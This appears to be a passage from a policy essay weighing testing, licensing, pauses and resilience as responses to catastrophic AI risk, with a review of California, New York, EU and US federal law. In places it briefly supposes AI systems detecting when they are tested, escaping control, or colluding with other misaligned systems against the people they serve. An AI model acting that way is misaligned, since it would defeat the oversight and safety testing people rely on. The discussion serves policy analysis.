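The case for requiring outside testing by law depends on testers finding dangers that a company would miss or keep quiet about. There is fairly good evidence that they can measure a model's hacking ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Voluntary testing doesn't make a legal duty unnecessary, because a company that invites testers can choose what they examine, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

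Opponents can reply that a test is worse than none if models can detect it and officials and customers still trust the result. For now, that is a good reason to require testing and publish the findings without treating a pass as proof of safety.

**Licensing** models before release would cost far more, mostly through delay. If ten new models a year were each worth $2 billion a year to their users, holding each back for three months would cost them $5 billion in total. Small developers might also struggle to pay for the application.

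A licensing system makes sense only if some models are too dangerous to release without approval and regulators can tell which ones. The evidence for both is reasonable for hacking. It is weaker for biological weapons, where test results do not show whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work, and weakest for loss of control, where no accepted test exists. The best argument against a general licence is that a regulator without a good test would have to approve models blindly or refuse nearly all of them.

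Tokson favours early regulation but accepts that a rule may still be unjustified if the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms it prevents. This is a much greater worry for licensing than for disclosure. A narrower licensing requirement would be easier to defend, such as one that applied only to publishing highly capable models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

Licensing has to justify its cost compared with cheaper options, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, outside testing would prevent 30 percent of such disasters, and licensing would prevent 50 percent. Compared with doing nothing, licensing cuts the yearly chance by 1 in 2,000 and passes the break-even test in the table. Compared with testing, it cuts the chance by only a further 1 in 5,000, and it would take a further cut of about 1 in 2,800 to justify the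 extra $4.7 billion.

**A pause in training frontier models** would sacrifice the most, including treatments that AI might have helped to discover. It would be much easier to justify if the disaster killed a tenth of humanity, because the pause would then need to lower the yearly chance of disaster by only about 1 in 100,000. The case for a pause therefore depends on the most extreme harms, for which the evidence is weakest.

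Supporters of a pause have to show that continuing risks an irreversible catastrophe, that no lesser measure would reduce the risk enough, and that other developers would stop too. They can cite the expert estimates and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but neither shows that anyone is about to build superintelligence or that an unaligned one would kill everyone. The objection that a rival would continue is even harder to answer, because a pause that fails for this reason does not meet even the suitability requirement of proportionality.

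Governments could prepare for a pause on much less evidence than they would need to order one. They could agree on which findings would trigger a pause and develop ways to check that everyone had stopped. Some bans, such as one on giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, also need far less evidence than licensing does, because they would give up almost no benefits.

### Thresholds, expiry dates and reviews

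Legislators can make a rule easier to justify by limiting whom it covers. A law that applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or only to companies with $500 million in revenue, exempts students and small firms. This reduces the total burden and limits it to companies that can afford to comply.

Computing and revenue thresholds are poor measures of danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and California's SB 53 would no longer cover it. The European Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk, but this helps only if it notices them in time. Revenue is a worse measure in one respect, because a laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing, and escape the duties that SB 53 reserves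 for large developers.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This limits the damage a mistaken law would do, so legislators can reasonably pass a law with a sunset clause on weaker evidence. But they may renew the law out of habit, or let a useful one lapse because they are deadlocked. Companies may also delay compliance if they expect the law to disappear. And a sunset clause does little to make a pause safer to try, since ending the pause would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment it delayed.

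Legislators deciding whether to renew a law would learn almost nothing from the absence of a catastrophe. Even if the yearly chance were 1 in 500, five years without one would be 99 percent likely. They would learn more from test results, near misses and evidence of whether companies had changed their behaviour.

Scheduled reviews avoid the risk of a law lapsing by accident, because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. But they can become a formality, especially if an agency reviews its own work and faces no consequences for missing the deadline. A fixed schedule may also be too slow for AI, because a model released a few months after a review can make its findings obsolete. Legislators could require an extra review whenever a model passes a stated test or causes a serious incident, though someone would have to decide when that had happened.

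The antibiotics ban shows that provisional rules can last. In 1998 the EU described the ban as an interim measure that it might reconsider after further research. In 2006 it extended the ban to all antibiotics used to make animals grow faster. Stronger evidence of resistance may well have justified the extension, but a company would be unwise to assume that an AI rule described as temporary will be lifted.

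## The objection that early regulation is premature or does harm

The objection that AI regulation is premature is separate from the objection that it does harm, though critics often make both. A rule is premature if nobody yet knows what it should require, and harmful if it raises the risk or costs more than it saves. Governments can learn from research what to require, but research will not help if even a well-designed rule would drive developers to a country with weaker safeguards. Some premature rules also do little harm. For example, requiring developers to test models for an ability that nobody can yet measure would mostly waste money.

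### Whether anyone knows what to require

To write a rule, legislators have to sort a technology into categories, and early on they may choose the wrong ones. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives two examples. A law might treat all AI in insurance as high-risk, though some of it decides claims and some only turns scanned forms into text. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions would give companies no reason to try new kinds of human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor use these examples to argue for flexible rules, not against regulation.

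The computing thresholds in laws on catastrophic risk pose a similar problem, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that governments should test what a model can do instead. Some abilities come from outside the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of someone combining a model with sensitive biological data, which a rule about training would not cover.

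A poorly targeted rule can also last for years. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Officials correctly expected criminals to use encryption but underestimated how much everyone else would need it. Courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

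Waiting to regulate also has disadvantages. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early on. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that it is hard to change. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Adam Thierer, who favours permitting new technologies by default, compares the later stage to putting a genie back in its bottle in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). Chesterman (2023) concludes that the real question about emerging technologies is when to regulate them. Shen (2026) thinks the dilemma is worse for AI because developers change it quickly, its workings are opaque, and its failures can cascade across many sectors.

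The Collingridge dilemma is a good reply to anyone who assumes waiting has no downside, but it does not show that early rules are better, because half of it is the objection that regulators know too little. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct rather than trying to predict the future. That advice favours laws that a legislature can easily amend and counts against irreversible steps such as publishing a possibly dangerous model.

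How much regulators know depends on the kind of danger. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the law professor Edward Parson finds that governments have managed new technologies fairly well when the harm arose in a familiar way. Engineers could predict what a new factory's smoke would do without understanding everything about the factory. The hardest cases involved a newly discovered kind of harm, such as the damage refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer.

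By Parson's test, the charge of prematurity is fairly weak against rules on biological weapons and hacking. A pathogen designed with AI would spread like any other, and public health officials know a good deal about how pathogens spread. The charge is stronger against detailed technical rules on loss of control, because nobody has seen a permanent loss of control happen. Parson also lists AI among the loosely defined technologies whose names cover very different activities, so a rule about "AI" can easily cover too much or too little.

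Where waiting would be too dangerous, Parson suggests adopting controls before anyone knows their ideal terms, and letting expert agencies tighten or loosen them as knowledge improves. He acknowledges that this would shift some power from elected legislatures to technical experts. This is a particular worry with AI because many of the experts work for the companies the agency would regulate.

### Whether rules could make matters worse

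Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large AI companies could benefit from rules even without influencing them, because some compliance costs are the same for firms of any size. A safety team costing $8 million a year is a minor expense for the largest developers but would take 40 percent of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million a year. The Wire Science suggests that companies have another motive to talk about extinction, because warning about a hypothetical threat demands less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI already does.

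Legislators can address the concern about costs by exempting small firms, as California did for the heaviest duties in SB 53. OpenAI's backers showed little sign of expecting safety laws to help the company when they spent money to oppose the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Regulatory capture is a more serious danger with licensing, because a licensing agency would probably need staff and advice from the largest developers and could keep new competitors out just by working slowly.

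Exemptions for small firms help less with open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer that has published a model cannot withdraw it or monitor its users, so a law requiring either would effectively ban publishing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within about ten years, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that most attempts to regulate AI safety have exempted open-source projects. It also expects corporate models to become dangerous first. But if open models are only months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, they could become dangerous less than a year later, and the exemption would then be out of date.

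Strict rules might also push development to rival countries. Suppose one country hosts all frontier development, with a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster, and a new rule would halve that chance. Suppose too that the same work would carry a 2 percent chance abroad, and that the risk in each place is proportional to how much of the work happens there. The rule then lowers the total risk unless more than a third of the work moves. A weaker rule that cut the domestic risk by a tenth would raise the total risk if more than about 9 percent of the work moved. Companies have little reason to leave over rules that cost them little, so the rules most likely to raise the total risk are those that are expensive to follow and do little to reduce domestic risk.

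Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a race is inevitable. American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made unsafe companies pay for the harm they did. Safety may even help a company compete. Among the leading self-driving car firms, Waymo was the most cautious and came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries also have reason to avoid accidents, which mainly hurt whichever country allows them. Even governments that raced to build nuclear weapons did not race to build unsafe nuclear power stations.

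This reply works for ordinary accidents but not for catastrophes that cross borders, such as a pandemic. It also leaves out military AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The AI Futures Project objects that the US military depends on models from civilian companies, so military rivalry will affect civilian rules. *AI is not normal technology*, an online essay, draws the opposite policy lesson from this rivalry, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

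A government can reduce developers' incentive to move by applying its rules to models sold in its market, even if they were built elsewhere. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers could still withhold their products from Europe, but they would lose a large market. A pause in training is harder to enforce through rules on sales, because a foreign developer could continue training without selling anything.

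Restrictions could also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing, export controls and bans on open models. If thousands of products relied on a few approved models, an attacker could exploit one flaw in all of them. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Limiting access would also leave fewer outside researchers able to find such flaws.

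The AI Futures Project answers that a few large companies are easier to supervise than thousands of small ones. A government trying to cut off money to terrorists, for example, would rather deal with several big banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Both sides have a point, because central control makes it easier to stop outsiders from misusing AI but also gives whoever is in control more opportunity to misuse it.

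Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that governments would keep demanding more power as AI improved, so they ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They say control has already gone too far, and cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. That designation did not come from a safety law, though, so refusing to regulate catastrophic risk would not have prevented it. The concentration argument hardly applies to a duty to publish safety plans, because such a duty does not limit who may build AI.

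The harm from delay is the easiest to overlook, because nobody can identify the people a missing product would have helped. Food irradiation is a small example. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that US regulators stopped approving new uses in the late 1960s and did not resume until the 1980s. International reviews found the food safe, and the US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs. Yet many shoppers did not want irradiated food even after regulators allowed it, so the rules caused only part of the loss.

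Regulation can also speed adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures legally valid and helped people trust online business. The harm done by delay is therefore mainly an argument against a pause or a slow licensing system.

### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* sets out the most developed alternative to restricting models. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, because such technologies transform societies over decades, as people reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned entire buildings to suit it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, societies should have time to notice and correct most problems.

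They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. One reason is that dangerous requests to a model are often indistinguishable from harmless ones. A criminal who wants a persuasive email to steal passwords may make the same request as a marketer. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the email.

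Limits on models also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would take $10 million after four years, which far more people could afford.

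But Bernardi and colleagues want societies to adapt as well as limit models. Limits can help with adaptation, since holding back a model for a few months gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor support some preventive regulation. They expect transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, among other policies, to help however AI develops. SB 53 contains all three in some form, and the AI Futures Project also supports them, despite expecting much faster progress. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose rules that restrict who may have powerful AI.

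The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come mainly from using AI and not from developing it. OpenAI's agents were still in testing, so businesses' slow adoption of new technology gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected organisations to try out a system on less important work before trusting it with important work. Still, the companies' staff contained the attack, which is what resilience should achieve.

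The AI Futures Project disputes that AI will spread slowly. It argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and it cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Using a chatbot for advice is a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital around AI, so the figure does not refute the comparison with electricity, but it does show that people may rely on AI for serious decisions long before any institution has checked it.

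### Which threats resilience can meet

Resilience has the best record against cyberattacks. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that search software for flaws far faster than a person could. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these tools have mainly helped defenders, because companies can examine their own systems more thoroughly than an attacker can. They concede that teenagers managed to bring down major websites in the early days of the internet. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators often lack the staff to repair every flaw that AI finds, so a government that relies on resilience will have to pay for help.

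Resilience can also do much to protect against biological weapons, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for parts of dangerous viruses. US policy already directs federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen orders. An attacker with private money could look for a supplier that does not, so the protection is incomplete unless every supplier screens.

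Even good defences might not stop a pandemic from becoming catastrophic. An attacker has to release a contagious pathogen only once, and it could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine. *Small models, big threats* warns that defensive AI may be poorly suited to threats where attacking is easier than defending. Resilience to pandemics is very useful alongside limits on models, but relying on it instead of those limits would be risky.

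Resilience is least reliable against loss of control. Secure computers could keep an escaped model from running on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against criminals to help against misaligned AI too. But defenders would probably also use AI, and the AI Futures Project objects that if both sides' systems were misaligned, they might cooperate and ignore the people they were supposed to serve. Society also could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

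Narayanan and Kapoor give this danger low priority because they consider it speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The comparison supports research more than neglect, because astronomers took the 2 percent chance seriously enough to track the asteroid closely.

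A government could also choose resilience and then fail to provide it. Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested. Narayanan and Kapoor think American governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies, legislatures and local bodies to act together, which is much harder than restricting a few companies. Resilience also moves much of the cost from AI developers to taxpayers, hospitals and schools. That may be worth it for society as a whole, but it seems unfair if the developers keep the profits.

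### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think warnings of catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does. Price quotes the words "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" from a 2023 editorial in *Nature*.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024. Study 1 included 3,000 Americans, Study 2 included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 included 4,800 Americans.

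Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome and, in the later studies, how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would be.

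Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both Study 1 and Study 3. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. People thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

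One result in Study 2 suggested distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger Study 3 instead found a small rise that could easily be due to chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion.

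These experiments are weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, but a committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. A better test of political distraction would compare how much time legislators gave to present harms before and after warnings about extinction became common.

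The available evidence does not suggest that work on existential risk has crowded out other work. The AI Futures Project estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. The group wants more work on misalignment, so it has a reason to overstate the gap, but the gap is large. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who studied how to win public support for AI governance, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They report that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

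According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against restricting models does not extend to laws on present harms, namely deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. A legislature can address those harms whatever it believes about the risk of extinction.

### What happened with earlier technologies

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power. According to Parson, the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected deaths round to zero, though the evacuation at Fukushima caused about 50 deaths. Chernobyl, by far the worst accident, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and one estimate projects about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. If fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running,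 it may have caused many more deaths than it prevented.

But the low death toll does not show that strict rules were unnecessary, since Parson attributes it largely to precautions built into the industry, such as backup systems and careful training. Construction also declined for reasons other than regulation. Hansen and Tickner note that by late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine, mainly because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. Safety rules probably caused some of those costs, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to regulation. The useful lesson for AI regulation is to count the harm done by whatever people would use in place of the restricted technology.

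Genetically modified crops are a better example of overregulation, at least on food safety. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than conventional ones. Hansen and Tickner had earlier classified the evidence on genetically modified organisms as unsettled. Environmental effects differ by crop, so some restrictions may have been sensible even if fears about eating the food were mistaken.

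Governments can also regulate too late, as they did with asbestos and leaded petrol. A British factory inspector reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. Workers making the lead additive for petrol died of poisoning in 1924, but the US government let sales continue and did not order refiners to cut the lead until the 1970s. Most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are false negatives like these, in which governments had early warnings and did not act.

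These cases are strong arguments against waiting for conclusive proof but weaker ones for acting before any harm has occurred, because people had already died when regulators chose to wait. Once asbestos and lead were in widespread use, their manufacturers had strong reasons to resist regulation, as Collingridge would have predicted. AI companies are already large enough to resist it too.

Recombinant DNA research is the closest precedent for restraint before harm. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, and some feared that they might create a dangerous organism by accident. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under new safety precautions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the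 following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

This shows that early restraint need not become permanent. Parson cautions that the scientists may have judged the risk well or may only have been lucky, since the absence of a disaster fits both explanations. He also explains that control was unusually easy because the researchers formed a small community and the public agencies that paid for much of the work could attach conditions to the money. AI companies are competing for enormous profits and pay for most of their own research, so a voluntary pause would be much harder to maintain.

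### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Individual precedents are easy to choose selectively. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to be more systematic. They searched the literature for cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and found 88. They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk was not real. Only four cases qualified. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists all 88, which fall into these groups:

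| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were food irradiation, saccharin, swine flu and a crop disease called Southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin, a sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and the United States began requiring a warning label in 1977. Scientists later concluded that saccharin does not affect people the same way. Hansen and Tickner argue that governments can quickly correct a false positive, but the saccharin label stayed until 2000.

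The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme shows that precaution can also cause deaths. After a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an American army base, President Gerald Ford ordered vaccines for the entire population. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had proposed stockpiling the vaccine until the threat was clearer, but officials rejected this because they feared that distribution would take too long. Governments that build the capacity to regulate AI before using it must also consider whether they would have time to act in a crisis.

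The review is good evidence that many favourite examples of overregulation are weak. Critics had called acid rain, mercury in fish and damage to the ozone layer false alarms, and all three were among the cases reviewed. But the finding of four false positives in 88 cases does not show how often precautionary rules turn out to be needless, because Hansen and colleagues started from allegations rather than a representative sample of rules. Many of the allegations came from a few books by critics of regulation. Two of the four false positives did not restrict a product. One was a vaccination campaign and the other was a decision to plant more corn.

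The definition also makes false positives hard to find. Showing that something is harmless can take decades, and a case counted as unsettled until the evidence was strong. If half of the 32 unsettled risks proved unreal, false positives could rise from four to as many as 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, accuses Hansen and colleagues of using questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

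A rule can also be excessive when the danger is real. A rule that cost $1 billion to prevent one minor injury would be terrible, but it would not count as a false positive. Most objections to AI licensing are of this kind. Many opponents accept that AI could do serious harm but think licensing would cost too much or work too poorly.

Innovations that never appeared are even harder to assess. Hansen and Tickner argue that precaution often encourages invention, and they note that the swine flu programme led to a national system for monitoring disease. Although researchers can trace inventions that followed a rule, they cannot list the ones it prevented. If a rule delayed an AI model needed to invent a medicine, the missing medicine would not appear among the 88 cases or in any similar review.

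## What governments have accepted as grounds for regulation

On September 29, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to guard against catastrophe. Exactly one year later, he signed a second bill, SB 53. AI had caused no catastrophe in the meantime, so either the evidence had improved in some other way or SB 53 required less of developers.

### California's vetoed bill

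*Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have needed a yearly outside audit. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that they would have needed the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled. The bill's findings named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks as possible threats.

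In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that a threshold based on size would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people would use a model and for imposing strict standards on even a large system's most basic functions.

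The objection about size is reasonable, but it mostly supports covering more models. The objection about use is weak for catastrophic risks, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether its developer sells it to hospitals or offers it as a chatbot.

Senator Scott Wiener replied that Newsom had accused the bill both of going too far and of not going far enough. In a statement from his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to write it. He was right about the inconsistency, but the experts' credentials were not evidence that audits or a ban on unsafe releases would work.

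### What had changed by the time of SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he recruited experts to advise the state. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report argued that legislators could rely on simulations and the history of other industries as well as on harm that had already happened. Its example was that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The report also said that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the March draft, partly because of what the companies' own tests had found.

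They did not endorse any bill, but MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that they strongly emphasised transparency and reporting, and that Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include their findings.

The evidence had therefore improved, though it still came mainly from tests and experiments. The duties changed much more than the evidence did. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

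| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Unsafe releases | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Safety plan | Required | Required; the developer must publish it and follow it |
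| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, for a first violation that causes or threatens harm | $1 million per violation |

The lighter burden probably mattered more than the new evidence in Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. The bill kept two features he had objected to in the first bill. It selects models by computing power, so it misses small, dangerous ones, and it takes no account of where people use a model. But it dropped the most burdensome measures. The new evidence may still have made it harder for him to veto a second bill.

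The legislature also gave a reason that does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. It found that major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but that some of their reporting is too inconsistent to protect the public. A duty to publish suits that problem. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

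The industry was divided over the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the opponents. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. When Newsom signed it, he called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

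On September 9, 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products (Reuters, via Geo News, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules*, 2026). This was one of the subjects that SB 53 had left out.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, like California's, accepted a duty to disclose but rejected a general rule against unsafe releases. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Hochul signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and they replaced the ban with duties close to California's. New York's law is stricter in some respects. For example, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

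The EU goes further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and problems in keeping AI aligned with human intent. They contain no estimate of how likely any of these is.

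The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more openly precautionary. It cites the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. A company that signs also promises to go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way.

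Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

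*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, finds a broad consensus on how to regulate frontier AI, though governments still disagree over definitions and which models to cover. It warns that such details have often delayed legislation.

### The federal case for holding back

The Trump administration has been more concerned that the United States might fall behind. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, presents AI as a race that the country must win and recommends removing rules that slow developers down. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The order's main justification was that 50 different sets of rules would hold American companies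 back. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take Congress or the courts.

The EU also wanted to avoid having different rules in each country, so it wrote one set for all member states. Wanting uniform rules is therefore not an argument against rules on catastrophic risk.

The administration has not dismissed the danger in practice. Under the Action Plan, officials were to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. The same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos in a restricted form, with added safeguards.

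A government that opposes general rules was willing to stop particular models. This approach lets officials act quickly, but developers have little idea beforehand what will get a model stopped, and outsiders may never learn whether the evidence was sound. A published rule would take longer to write but would be easier to check.

In September, after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026) and that his priority was to keep the country ahead of China (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Days later he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He then called the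 fear of imminent extinction a "hoax" and said that the only guardrails the country needed were a smart president and the United States itself (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

Trump made two different claims. If the fear is a hoax, a rule aimed only at preventing extinction wastes money, however little it costs. If losing to China would be worse, a rule that slowed American developers could be a mistake even if the fear is justified. The argument about China is much stronger, but it also rests on a predicted harm that has not happened.

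### Congress and the September warnings

Members of Congress had been writing bills on catastrophic risk well before September 2026. The main proposals are these:

| Proposal | Date | Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Developers submit information to the Department of Energy before deployment |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Federal rules for frontier models; three-year override of state laws |
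| House audit bill | July 2026 | Six members from both parties | Security audits by accredited independent auditors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Lieu, Moran | Homeland Security could order emergency action against a model, such as a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 2026 | Sanders, Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a regulator sets safety rules |
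| Senate draft | September 2026 | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override of state laws |

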